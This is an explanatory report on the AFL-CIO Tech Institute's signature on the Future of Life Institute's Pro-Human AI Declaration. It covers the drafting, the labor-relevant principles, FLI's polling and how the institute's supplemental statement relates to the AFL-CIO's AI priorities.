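# The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and labor's demands in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

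## The declaration and the labor organizations that signed it

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is a statement of 33 principles about how companies should build and use artificial intelligence (AI) and how society should keep control of it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, convened a coalition and published the declaration with it on 4 March 2026. The preamble contrasts two ways to develop AI. In the first, AI replaces people "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs and decisions. The signers call this the "race to replace" and reject it. In the second, people keep control of AI tools that extend their abilities.

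The principles stand under five headings. Keeping Humans in Charge deals with human control of AI systems and the means to shut them down, and Avoiding Concentration of Power with monopolies and the sharing of wealth. Protecting the Human Experience is mostly about children, families and chatbots. Human Agency and Liberty covers privacy and civil freedoms, while Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies covers legal liability and safety standards. Each principle is a sentence or two long, and they vary a good deal in how specific they are. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Another would bring criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI systems that cause catastrophic harm. At the vaguer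 end, the signers ask that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly", without a word on how. (The newspaper Dawn counted 34 principles in its report on the launch. The published text has 33.)

FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the press release that announced the declaration. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. It also organized the Statement on Superintelligence, which also calls for a prohibition. The unions that signed the declaration were therefore joining a project that an AI safety group, not a labor organization, had started.

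The labor organizations signed alongside an unusual mix of people. Individual signers include Steve Bannon, the former chief strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, as well as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did Daron Acemoğlu and David Autor, economists known for their work on technology and jobs. By April 2026, more than 250 organizations had signed, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, and many small firms and local groups.

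### The AFL-CIO and the correction

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a technology policy body that AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler created in 2021, signed the declaration. The AFL-CIO itself, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States, did not sign, though accounts of the declaration often count it among the signers.

The mistaken listing of the AFL-CIO as a signatory came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article for the technology news site The Verge, originally relied on FLI information that included the AFL-CIO as a signatory. After FLI corrected the information, The Verge changed the article and added a note identifying the signatory as the Tech Institute, "a separate entity". The current press release on FLI's website lists the Tech Institute, but not the AFL-CIO, among the supporters.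 The same is true of the signer list that accompanied FLI's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of voters about the principles, in a copy from April 2026.

"A separate entity" is legally accurate, but it gives readers little idea of how close the two bodies are or why the difference between them matters. Both depend on how the AFL-CIO works.

### A federation of self-governing unions

By its own count, the AFL-CIO had 63 member unions with nearly 15 million workers in October 2025. Each union has its own constitution, elects its own officers and negotiates its own contracts with employers over pay and working conditions. The federation lobbies, campaigns in elections, supports organizing drives and speaks for unions as a group, but it does not bargain for them. A member union that dislikes a federation policy can say so and stay, or it can leave, as the Teamsters did in 2005.

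A convention of delegates sets policy for the federation as a whole. In its year-end report, the AFL-CIO (2022) called the convention "our highest governing body" and said delegates met in Philadelphia that June to choose leaders and set priorities. Executive officers run the organization from day to day. A general board that includes the chief officer of every member union advises them, according to Infoplease's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*. This structure gives the unions a good deal of influence over what the federation says in their name, but the federation has much less power over what a union says on its own behalf.

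### The Tech Institute

The Tech Institute (formally the AFL-CIO Technology Institute) grew out of a recommendation by an AFL-CIO commission on the future of work, according to the institute's 2025 job posting, *Executive Director*. It does research and education on how technology changes work, and it helps unions prepare for those changes.

The Tech Institute filed its first tax return as a 501(c)(3) organization, the category in US tax law for charities and educational bodies, according to the copy reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq. Donors can deduct gifts to such an organization from their taxable income, but it may not support political candidates and may do only a limited amount of lobbying. The filing lists the AFL-CIO as a related organization under section 501(c)(5), the category for labor unions, which have much more freedom to lobby and take part in politics. The Tech Institute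 reported no lobbying that year and no members. Unlike a union, it therefore has no workers to represent in bargaining and no membership that could vote on a statement such as the declaration.

In other respects the two bodies overlap heavily. The filing lists three voting board members: Shuler, the Tech Institute's president; Fred Redmond, its treasurer; and Amanda Ballantyne, its secretary and executive director. It also lists Richard Trumka, who led the AFL-CIO until his death in August 2021, as a deceased president. The related organization paid all three board members, and none drew a salary from the Tech Institute, even though Ballantyne worked 40 hours a week as its director. Grantable's *Afl-cio Technology Institute*, a profile in a grants database, shows that Shuler and Redmond were still president and treasurer in the 2024 filing. At that time they also held the two highest offices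 in the AFL-CIO.

The Tech Institute is also financially close to the AFL-CIO, though less so than at first. Cause IQ's *AFL-CIO Technology Institute* records that all of the institute's first-year revenue, $895,804, came from the federation as program support and office space. Annual revenue had reached about $6.3 million by the 2024 filing. The AFL-CIO gave some $4.2 million between 2022 and 2024, by Grantable's tally, or roughly two fifths of the revenue the Tech Institute reported for those years. Outside funders now give to it directly, including the Ford Foundation, whose *AFL-CIO Technology Institute* grant of $250,000 was approved in September 2025.

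Cause IQ classes the Tech Institute as a "subordinate organization" of the AFL-CIO, while The Verge calls it a "separate entity." The two descriptions are compatible. The institute has its own legal existence, board, budget and staff, but the federation's leaders founded it, headed it and paid for much of it.

Ed Wytkind was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's interim executive director in October 2025. On 23 February 2026, nine days before the declaration came out, Smith (2026) reported in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute* that Lauren McFerran would be the new executive director. McFerran is a former chairman of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections and rules on unfair labor practices.

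### What the signature commits anyone to

Signing the declaration creates no legal duty, but critics or allies can later hold signers to the principles they endorsed. Signers could qualify their support. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

The Tech Institute's signature therefore commits only the Tech Institute. It does not make the 33 principles AFL-CIO policy, which the federation sets through its own convention and officers. The AFL-CIO had published a separate set of AI principles in October 2025. The signature also does not commit the 63 member unions, which would have been free to take a different view even if the federation itself had signed. A signature from either organization would not mean that 15 million workers had endorsed the declaration.

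The distinction between the AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute is arguably a technicality, because the same people lead both. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, heads the institute, so it is unlikely to sign a public statement that the federation's leaders oppose. *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler Named to TIME’s Fourth Annual List*, a 2026 announcement, describes "the AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute" as working together under Shuler. It is fair to read the signature as a sign of goodwill from the federation's leaders.

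The declaration lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute as a signatory, but not the AFL-CIO itself. The federation does sign statements on AI under its own name. A 2026 letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor, lists "AFL-CIO" and "AFL-CIO Tech Institute" as separate signatories. FLI signed that letter too, so the federation had no general objection to appearing beside it. The federation's absence from the declaration does not prove that it disagreed with any of the principles, since it may have left the matter to its specialists. But the Tech Institute's signature cannot be treated as the federation's.

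### The other labor signers

Two unions signed in their own right, and both belong to the AFL-CIO. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) represents teachers and other school, health care and public employees. SAG-AFTRA represents actors, broadcasters and other performers. Their endorsements are stronger evidence of what unions think than the Tech Institute's, because both unions have members, elected leaders and contracts to negotiate.

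Senior figures from both unions also signed as individuals. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, signed and told Nguyen that the AFT and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She also helped draft the declaration, but did not attend the meeting in New Orleans where the coalition settled the text. The signers from SAG-AFTRA include its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, at least six people who listed a seat on one of the union's boards as their affiliation, and Erik Passoja, a former co-chair of its technology committee in Los Angeles. Several well-known performers also signed, including Frances Fisher and Alyson Stoner. A personal signature commits only the signer, but so many from one union suggest that interest in the declaration reached well beyond the union's head office.

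The Tech Institute already had ties to both unions. Cause IQ lists grants of $50,000 each from the Tech Institute to SAG-AFTRA and an Illinois affiliate of the AFT for research on platforms, and SAG-AFTRA gave the Tech Institute $15,000 in 2024. The declaration's three labor signatories therefore come from one part of the labor movement and had worked together before.

Nguyen's article also names the "Screen Writers Guild" as a labor signer, but no writers' union is on the April 2026 list. The name is an outdated one that Hollywood's screenwriters used for their union in the 1930s. That union's successors are the Writers Guild of America West and the Writers Guild of America East. The article's "Screen Writers Guild" is most likely a mistake for the Screen Actors Guild, the "SAG" in SAG-AFTRA. FLI's press release from the same day lists SAG-AFTRA as a supporting organization, whereas Nguyen's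 article mentions SAG-AFTRA only in connection with individual members. The Verge's corrections do not address the name.

No other large American union signed the declaration. The closest signatory is the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, a professional body. The Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees signed the letter that the Economic Policy Institute published, but not the declaration. Labor's formal support for the 33 principles comes from two of the AFL-CIO's 63 unions and the federation's technology institute.

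## How the declaration was drafted and what it says about work

The declaration was developed at several in-person workshops before the coalition ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's press release. An earlier gathering in Manhattan was a trial run. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, had invited him to both cities.

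Nguyen's article places the New Orleans meeting in "early January", but the Future of Life Institute gives the dates 26 to 28 January 2026 at the head of the published text. The event page gives the same dates. A later petition page credits the text to the institute and dates it 28 January, the last day of the meeting. The organizer's dates are more likely to be right.

### The New Orleans meeting

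About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel, without knowing in advance who else would be there, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or who attended. Nguyen reported that the list of attendees was still private in March, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) event page lists about 100 people, in alphabetical order as far as T. They include a dozen FLI staff and several people from Worldview Studio who handled design and logistics, so the list is compatible with the figure of about 90. It also includes two staff members of the conservative Heritage Foundation and the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union.

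FLI invited none of the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen corporate interests dominate other events on AI and society through their size and money. FLI had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when AI executives such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed its 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, said the declaration was not an attempt to redo those principles. He said former colleagues now ran large corporations and were racing one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

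The exclusion was not total, since the event page lists the heads of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI. Industry figures could also sign later. By December 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 908 individual signers, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft AI. But keeping the companies out of the drafting had a drawback for unions. A union contract binds an employer because the employer signs it, and no company able to automate large numbers of jobs helped write the declaration or made a promise in it.

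Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved of even the least popular position in the declaration, which means five or six of the 90 people in the room did not. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because FLI chose the guests and because drafters seeking broad agreement tend to drop or soften whatever divides people. The principle on lethal weapons may have been softened this way. Allen recalled quick agreement that AI alone should not control autonomous lethal weapons, yet the published principle rules out only AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Allen's other examples of easy agreement were children's emotional attachment to chatbots and legal personhood for AI, and none of the examples concerned work.

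### Agreement with the "spirit"

In the PDF of the declaration, FLI signed the preamble in its own name. The event page also credits the preamble to FLI and labels it a draft, though its wording matches the published version. In a sentence after the preamble, the signatories agree with "the spirit of the following principles".

That wording made the declaration easier to sign, because an organization could object to a phrase or even a whole principle and still join. It also lets each signer say later that it never meant to support a particular clause.

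Read strictly, the PDF's "spirit" sentence covers the 33 principles but not the preamble above them. The declaration's only direct reference to job loss is in the preamble, so a union that signed the PDF on those terms endorsed no statement about job loss. Most readers will not make this distinction, and it is hard to make on the declaration's website. In a copy from December 2026, the main text has neither the "spirit" sentence nor FLI's signature under the preamble, so the preamble and principles read as one joint statement. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute used the narrower wording in its attached supplemental statement, which supports the "spirit" of the principles.

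### Labor's part in the drafting

The New Orleans list includes Sunny Glottmann, the Tech Institute's policy and programs manager, and Wes McEnany, whose title at FLI was "Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder". It also includes Patrick Oakford, who directs work on worker power and economic security at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. No union officer is listed, but the list ends at T, so some may have attended without appearing on it, and Nguyen describes labor union representatives sitting next to church leaders.

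Randi Weingarten of the AFT, the labor leader with the clearest role in the text, was not in the room, but she worked on the draft after what she described as months of conversation with Tegmark. She saw similarities between FLI's outlook and the AFT's own guardrails for AI in schools. She favored joining because she thought lawmakers would feel more pressure on child safety from several unions acting with religious groups and allies in the other party than from the AFT alone.

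Participants at the New Orleans meeting discussed unions and jobs. The meeting shared its name with Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which argued for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. According to Richardson's post about the sessions for the G20 Interfaith Forum, also titled *Keep the Future Human*, participants described unions as one of the "countervailing forces" that could resist the idea that AI is unstoppable. They also talked about the need to deal with labor displacement and revive manufacturing. In another session, they discussed algorithms that make decisions about employment and lending, and proposed involving unions in making policy.

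Little of this reached the final text. Richardson does not say whether anyone proposed a principle on unions, so there is no evidence that the coalition rejected one. The declaration probably lacks one because conservatives and progressives could agree more easily that ordinary people should have a say over AI than that unions should give them that say.

### The clauses that bear on work

The preamble's warning about replacement lists four roles before "most jobs", and three of them are also occupations. Creators include the performers in SAG-AFTRA, counselors include therapists and school staff, and caregivers include nurses and home care workers. Because a preamble explains a text's purpose and creates no duties, any obligation to workers would have to come from the principles, five of which come closest to creating one.

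The Shared Prosperity principle calls for AI's benefits to be spread widely, but a law based on it would have to specify who must share, how much and how. A legislature could follow the principle by taxing AI profits, paying a public dividend or passing rules that raise wages. An AI company could argue that it already complies by offering a useful product at a low price. Unions have usually used "sharing gains" more narrowly, to mean higher pay or shorter hours for the workers whose output has risen. The principle allows that reading but does not require it.

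"Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" is the only one of the 33 principles that mentions work by name. It would require "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" for choices about how AI changes work, society and civic life. This principle has the most potential for labor because a company that automates a department without consulting anyone has acted unilaterally. But a law would have to specify whose support counts. A vote in Congress, a ballot among the affected employees and a contract ratified by union members would all be democratic, and they would give workers very different amounts of power. If Congress decided, the people who lose their jobs might have no special say. The law would also have to define which transitions are "major". The term probably excludes one employer's purchase of scheduling software, even though work usually changes through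 decisions of that size, repeated across thousands of workplaces.

**No Corporate Welfare** is a more concrete provision that would bar governments from bailing out AI corporations or exempting them from regulatory oversight. The ban on exemptions matters more for workers, because an exemption could free AI companies from rules on safety or discrimination that other employers have to follow. It is debatable whether a federal law that overrode state AI rules would count as an exemption, particularly if it replaced them with weaker federal rules. Despite its title, the provision does not cover ordinary subsidies, such as tax breaks for data centers, because they are neither exemptions from oversight nor bailouts.

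**Data Rights and Privacy** would give people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data in active AI systems, in training sets and in "derived inferences", meaning the conclusions software draws about them. A broad law on this model could let a warehouse worker see the productivity score a system had produced and challenge the data behind it. The principle does not limit what an employer may collect, and it does not address conflicts between a worker's right to delete a record and the employer's duty to keep it. Because it covers personal data rather than creative work, it could apply to a recording of an actor's voice but generally not to a screenplay or a news photograph.

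A neighboring principle, Psychological Privacy, would forbid AI to exploit data about the mental or emotional states of "users", a word that may leave out some workers. If an employer runs software to detect stress in a call center agent's voice, the user is arguably the employer, not the agent.

**AI Loyalty** applies to professions with fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put a client's or patient's interests first. An AI system that performs functions in health, finance, law or therapy would have to meet the same obligations as a human professional, including informed consent and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The principle is meant to protect patients and clients, but it might indirectly benefit professionals too, since a company could no longer undercut a human therapist with a chatbot that ignores the rules therapists must follow. However, it assumes that AI will do some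 of this work, and a system that met every duty could lawfully replace a human professional. Teaching is not among the examples, although American teachers, like therapists, generally have to report suspected child abuse.

Labor concerns also touch several principles written mainly for other purposes. The table sorts them by heading.

| Heading | Labor concern | Most relevant principles |
|---|---|---|
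| Keeping Humans in Charge | Software that makes decisions about workers | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable; Meaningful Human Control |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | Who decides on automation and who gains from it | Democratic Authority; Shared Prosperity; No Corporate Welfare |
| Protecting the Human Experience | Synthetic content that passes for human work | Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity |
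| Human Agency and Liberty | Data about workers; loss of skills; freedom to organize | Data Rights and Privacy; Avoiding Enfeeblement; Liberty |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | Professional standards; employers who blame the software | AI Loyalty; No Liability Shield |

Human control does not necessarily mean control by workers. A manager who lets software pick which employees to dismiss is a human who has decided to delegate. The human control principles concern the relation between people and machines, while much of labor's concern is about the relation between employers and employees.

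The Liberty principle, under which AI must not curtail freedom of association or certain other freedoms, may help unions more than its wording suggests. In international labor law, freedom of association includes the right to form and join a union, so a law based on the principle could forbid employers to use AI to identify and discourage employees who are trying to organize. In American constitutional law, however, freedom of association mainly protects people against the government, so the principle would help against private employers only if lawmakers extended it to them.

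The 33 principles leave out most of the vocabulary of labor policy. They do not mention unions, collective bargaining, layoffs, wages, workplace surveillance or copyright, and the words "worker" and "employer" do not appear. They are much more specific about chatbots, listing particular mental health risks that companies should test for before release.

### One phrase for several kinds of replacement

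The phrase "race to replace" connects the declaration to work more than any one clause does. According to Richardson's account, Aguirre used it in New Orleans for three trends: AI was becoming a substitute for human labor as well as a tool for attention, connection and intimacy; the race to AGI was a race to replace human work; and the race to superintelligence was a race for power. He later widened the set. The notes for the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* describe races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence.

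The phrase works for people with different fears because the verb "replace" can take so many objects. A parent can hear a warning about chatbots replacing a child's friends, a nurse can hear one about losing a job, and an AI safety researcher can hear one about machines taking over human decisions. In Hardin's press release, Aguirre spoke of AI companies eliminating jobs and concentrating power among "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said in the same release that AI should serve the family and "the American worker", and he accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of trying to "supplant the human person".

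Tegmark told Dawn that AI companies openly want to build superintelligence, "which, by definition, can replace every human job". If AI exceeds human ability at nearly every task, it can do nearly every job, so on this view job loss and loss of control both come from the effort to build superintelligence. A union that opposes mass replacement of workers therefore has a reason to oppose superintelligence, even if it has never taken an interest in AI safety.

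The definition establishes less than the slogan implies. It describes what such a system could do, but actual job losses also depend on cost, law, customers' preferences and employers' choices. The remedies also differ, since prohibiting superintelligence would not stop a company from replacing call center staff with existing software, and a strong union contract at that company would not stop a laboratory from building superintelligence. Someone who accepts that all these are forms of replacement still has to decide which ones to fight first, and how.

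The contrast between tools and replacements has a similar weakness, because a tool can amplify one person's work and still eliminate another's job. In the preamble, FLI favors trustworthy tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". If software lets one designer do the work of three, it amplifies that designer's potential, but the employer may dismiss the other two. Whether that happens depends on demand for the work and on who decides how to use the time saved. The preamble's better path would protect workers only if someone also settled those questions in their favor.

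Campaigners have since made the connection with jobs more explicit. *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), an online petition by the campaign group Ekō, reproduces the preamble and adds a pledge that calls on governments and technology companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships". The 33 principles contain no such direct call to protect work.

### What FLI's poll measured

FLI and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting and before publication. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. Respondents read pairs of statements and chose the one they agreed with more. In each pair, one statement gave a version of the declaration's position, and the other made a case for faster development with lighter rules.

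In the broadest pair, 80% chose the statement that AI should "serve people, not replace them", and 10% chose the opposite. The Future of Life Institute reported that 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the first statement. Results were similar for the other pairs, including those on human control of AI (77% to 11%) and legal responsibility for harms (72% to 15%). The narrowest margin was 69% to 16%, for preventing monopolies and sharing the benefits of AI widely.

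These large majorities cannot show what people think about jobs. The winning statement in the broadest pair combined the line about replacement with human control, protection for children, privacy and company accountability, so someone could have chosen it for any of these. FLI still presented the result as evidence that voters reject the "race to replace" approach to AI, though none of the statements used that phrase.

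The Future of Life Institute's full questionnaire, *AI Principles* (2026), contains no questions about job loss, pay, layoffs or unions. It mentions work only in the principle on democratic authority, which respondents are asked to rate. That item concerns who should decide how AI transforms work, so agreement with it does not show whether a respondent expects or fears unemployment.

Respondents rated their agreement with each principle and then chose between principles in pairs. The last column below gives each principle's score from those pairings. The score measures how strongly people preferred that principle to the others, not how many supported it.

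| Principle | Agree | Not sure | Disagree | Score against other principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Rights and Privacy | 76% | 14% | 10% | 65% |
| No Corporate Welfare | 70% | 19% | 10% | 45% |
| Shared Prosperity | 67% | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| AI Loyalty | 66% | 23% | 11% | 41% |
| Democratic Authority | 66% | 24% | 10% | 30% |

Democratic Authority, AI Loyalty and Shared Prosperity, all in this table, had the lowest agreement of any principles in the survey. Democratic Authority also came last in the direct comparisons. Few people opposed these principles, but about a quarter were unsure, perhaps because it is hard to picture what such general sentences would change.

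Small differences between the ratings deserve little weight, because respondents rated the same principle differently when asked about it twice. FLI apparently repeated the question by mistake. The principle, Capability Honesty, would require companies to describe their systems accurately, and it appears under two headings in the draft on the event page. Agreement was 83% the first time and 76% the second, while strong disagreement rose from 1% to 8%. Fatigue or careless answering is a more plausible explanation than a change of mind. The duplicate may also explain why Dawn counted 34 principles instead of 33.

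Unlike FLI's survey, a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about jobs directly. It found that 70% of Americans thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. The poll measured what people expect, not which policies they want, but it is better evidence of public concern about work than anything in FLI's survey.

### Are the principles too general?

Dawn reports that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. A more sympathetic reader could object instead that the principles are so general that they don't require anyone to do anything. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, came close to this objection when it noted that some provisions would need elaboration. Aguirre himself had asked participants in New Orleans for actionable progress instead of abstract ideals.

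Some of the principles meet that standard better than others. Lawmakers could turn the demand for an off-switch, or for criminal penalties for certain executives, into a bill without first having to decide what it meant. They would have to decide almost everything in a bill based on Shared Prosperity or Democratic Authority. The objection is therefore strongest for these two principles, which matter most to labor, and an employer could publicly support both without changing its practices.

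Two participants defended the declaration as a beginning. Weingarten told Nguyen that if the government will not act, people have to force it to, and "you start with a statement of principles". Allen hoped that a founding document would set the tone for a movement that nobody could engineer from above. This defense is reasonable, because a coalition that had tried to settle the details of labor law might never have produced a text, and a short list of shared aims can bring together groups that would not sign the same bill. But the declaration will be a beginning only if someone turns its principles into rules.

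FLI gave a more detailed answer in May 2026 with *A Better Path*, a series of essays by Aguirre. Donline (2026), a computer consultancy that signed the declaration, posted what appears to be the launch notice. The notice acknowledges that the declaration left questions open, including what "meaningful human control" requires technically and how legal liability should work. The framework it describes would give companies a market incentive to build controllable tools instead of autonomous agents, match oversight to a system's capability and risk, and govern computing power to close the route to superintelligence. The notice also promises a vision of economically competitive "Tool AI". It does not mention layoffs, bargaining or pay.

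Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate group of more than 50 organizations, with Tomicah Tillemann, who had signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute. One of the coalition's five areas of work is coordinating AI policy across states, countries and international bodies. Another is markets and economic impact, where its stated aim is to create demand and incentives for better AI products that bring broad economic benefits.

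## The Tech Institute's supplemental statement and its reasons for signing

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute dated its supplemental statement 4 March 2026, the day the declaration came out. The statement is about 300 words long, and the Future of Life Institute displays it at the bottom of the declaration's web page. About a third of the wording comes from the AI principles that the AFL-CIO published in October 2025. The rest appears to be the only explanation the Tech Institute has published for signing.

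### From human control to work

The Tech Institute begins by backing the "spirit" of the principles and the conviction that AI must serve people, "not the reverse", a phrase from the declaration's preamble. It then lists the five headings and affirms the need for each, without mentioning any of the 33 principles under them. This commits it to very little, since it could affirm the need for "Avoiding Concentration of Power" without taking a position on whether governments should break up AI monopolies, tax them or only monitor them.

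After the headings, the Tech Institute turns to work, which it calls "an essential element of human dignity" that "must be central to any policy debate around AI". This is a polite criticism of the declaration, only one of whose principles mentions work. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler was blunter in a June 2026 Fortune interview (Brady, 2026), calling workers "the most important stakeholder in this debate". She compared AI with the trade laws that sent production overseas, when "we did not include workers' voices, and we left them behind".

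The Tech Institute also refuses to concede "that AI adoption is inevitable". The AFL-CIO had made a narrower claim in October, that "harmful AI is not inevitable". That claim is compatible with AI reaching every workplace under rules that prevent harm, whereas the March wording leaves room to refuse the technology altogether. Shuler has also questioned the hurry, referring at a press conference to "this race that everybody seems to think we're in", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*.

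The Tech Institute probably did not mean to go as far as refusal. In October the AFL-CIO had written that Americans could shape "how, when and if" employers and agencies deploy new technology. In March the Tech Institute asked for workers to have a say in "when and how", omitting "if". *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* also returned to the narrower claim about harmful AI within two months, in its account of a Washington state union summit where the Tech Institute's new director, Lauren McFerran, spoke on 30 April.

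The Tech Institute's complaint is probably with employers who present AI as a settled matter, not with AI adoption as such. Ed Wytkind, then its interim director, described bargaining as "one of the best tools available to manage this transition" in The Verge's *Major federation of unions calls for ‘worker-centered AI’ future*. He cited the United Auto Workers, which worked with carmakers to automate their plants from the 1950s on. Unions that bargain over automation expect some of it to happen. Mills Rodrigo (2025) reports in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* that American unions in general took a similar position that autumn: AI could raise productivity and benefit society, but workers had to be involved.

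The Tech Institute's next argument, that AI "does not supersede the knowledge, experience, and hands-on work" that many jobs require, fits less well with FLI's fear that AI will become able to do almost any job. The two positions are compatible if the first describes present systems and the second describes future ones, but a union that tells a hospital the software is not good enough has a weaker case each time the software improves. The Tech Institute also argues that unions should have a say over the software however good it is, which avoids this problem.

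The Tech Institute wants workers to have that say so that AI "does not lead to the displacement of workers". Here too the March wording is stronger than in October, when the AFL-CIO asked for notice, income support and retraining if AI displaced people. Taken literally, the newer sentence sets a standard that few labor-saving technologies have met. The Tech Institute also lists training among the policies it wants, so it evidently still expects jobs to change.

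### The eight priorities

The list of policies is addressed to "federal, state, and local leaders". Its eight items are the headings of the AFL-CIO's October priorities, in the same order and the same words. The two closing sentences also come from the October text. The Tech Institute attached the federation's existing labor policy to the declaration without writing any new policy for it.

The AFL-CIO published that policy on 15 October 2025 as part of its Workers First Initiative on AI. Workers and unions across industries and public services contributed to it, according to the AFL-CIO's press release. Wytkind told The Verge that the federation had never before passed a unified technology agenda. Earlier agendas had usually focused on one sector or type of worker, but he could not name a sector that AI would leave unaffected. The federation combined the priorities with a nationwide education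 program and a task force, set up that summer, that campaigns for state and local AI laws.

The AFL-CIO was focused on a fight over regulation, and FLI's concern with superintelligence played no visible part. Two days before the launch, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill the federation supported, which would have required human oversight when employers used AI to fire or discipline people. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* contrasted the priorities with President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed agencies to remove "burdensome" rules.

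AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the dated text of the priorities, has a paragraph or more on each. In brief, the federation asks for the following:

1. Labor rights and collective bargaining: employers should negotiate the adoption of new technology with their workers.
2. Workplace guardrails: a person should review automated decisions, and workers should have a right to appeal them.
3. Copyright and intellectual property: AI companies should obtain consent and pay before they train on creative work.
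4. Training: unions and employers should run programs together, including apprenticeships.
5. Research and development: publicly funded AI research should include workers and unions.
6. Transparency and accountability: workers should get clear explanations of AI decisions, and the law should hold companies liable for harm.
7. Government procurement: agencies should refuse unsafe systems and negotiate with their staff before adopting tools that affect their work.
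8. Civil rights and democracy: the law should bar discriminatory algorithms and penalize the use of AI to undermine elections.

The sixth and eighth priorities overlap with the declaration's principles on liability, transparency and liberty, and the second partly overlaps with its principles on human control and data. The other five have no direct counterpart among the 33 principles. The priorities are more concrete than most of the declaration, though not always precise. For example, the AFL-CIO demands "serious consequences" for people who use technology against democracy and civil rights, but doesn't specify any. When The Verge asked, Wytkind mentioned court cases, fines and criminal charges as remedies that had protected workers in the past.

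### Two ways to qualify a signature

The Project Liberty Institute, by contrast, signed the declaration "in strong support of its animating vision." Its note said that two subjects, liability and how to keep AI markets competitive, would need more work before they could become policy. It did not say whether the institute wanted stricter liability, looser liability or only clearer drafting.

Its reservations concerned principles already in the declaration, whereas the Tech Institute objected to none of the principles and added a subject that the coalition had barely touched. Addressing those reservations might narrow the principles, while taking up the Tech Institute's note might add to them. The two changes could also conflict, because the AFL-CIO wants "significant financial penalties" when AI systems harm workers or the public and would have reason to resist any elaboration that softened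 liability.

The Project Liberty Institute's note is also easier to find than the Tech Institute's. On the Future of Life Institute's signer list, it appears directly under the Project Liberty Institute's name, while nothing appears under the Tech Institute's. Someone who read only that list would think the Tech Institute had signed without qualification.

### Does the Tech Institute support a ban on superintelligence?

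The declaration's proposed prohibition on superintelligence appears under Keeping Humans in Charge, the first heading that the Tech Institute affirmed. The Tech Institute chose to affirm the headings rather than the principles under them, although one could argue that affirming a heading also affirms its principles. Neither its statement nor the October priorities mention superintelligence, human extinction or the loss of control over AI systems.

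Labor leaders sometimes sound like AI safety campaigners. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation and co-chairs the AFL-CIO task force, said in the October press release that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". In AI safety, an existential threat usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Gonzalez went on to talk about deregulation and companies that harm workers "without accountability", which suggests she meant the term more broadly. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that Randi Weingarten of the AFT asked Congress and the administration to ensure that "the human being is in charge of society". The article covered robots and driverless taxis that could take people's jobs, not superintelligence.

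A simple explanation for the Tech Institute's silence on the prohibition of superintelligence is that the federation had no policy on the subject and the Tech Institute did not want to invent one. It may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel among unions, some of which hope to gain from the AI boom. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, unions saw opportunities for their members to build data centers, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would not stop that construction, but it might reduce demand for the largest sites. Fear of an unpopular position does not explain the silence, since 69% of likely voters in FLI's February poll agreed with the prohibition and 9% disagreed. The Tech Institute signed a declaration containing the prohibition but has not itself called for one.

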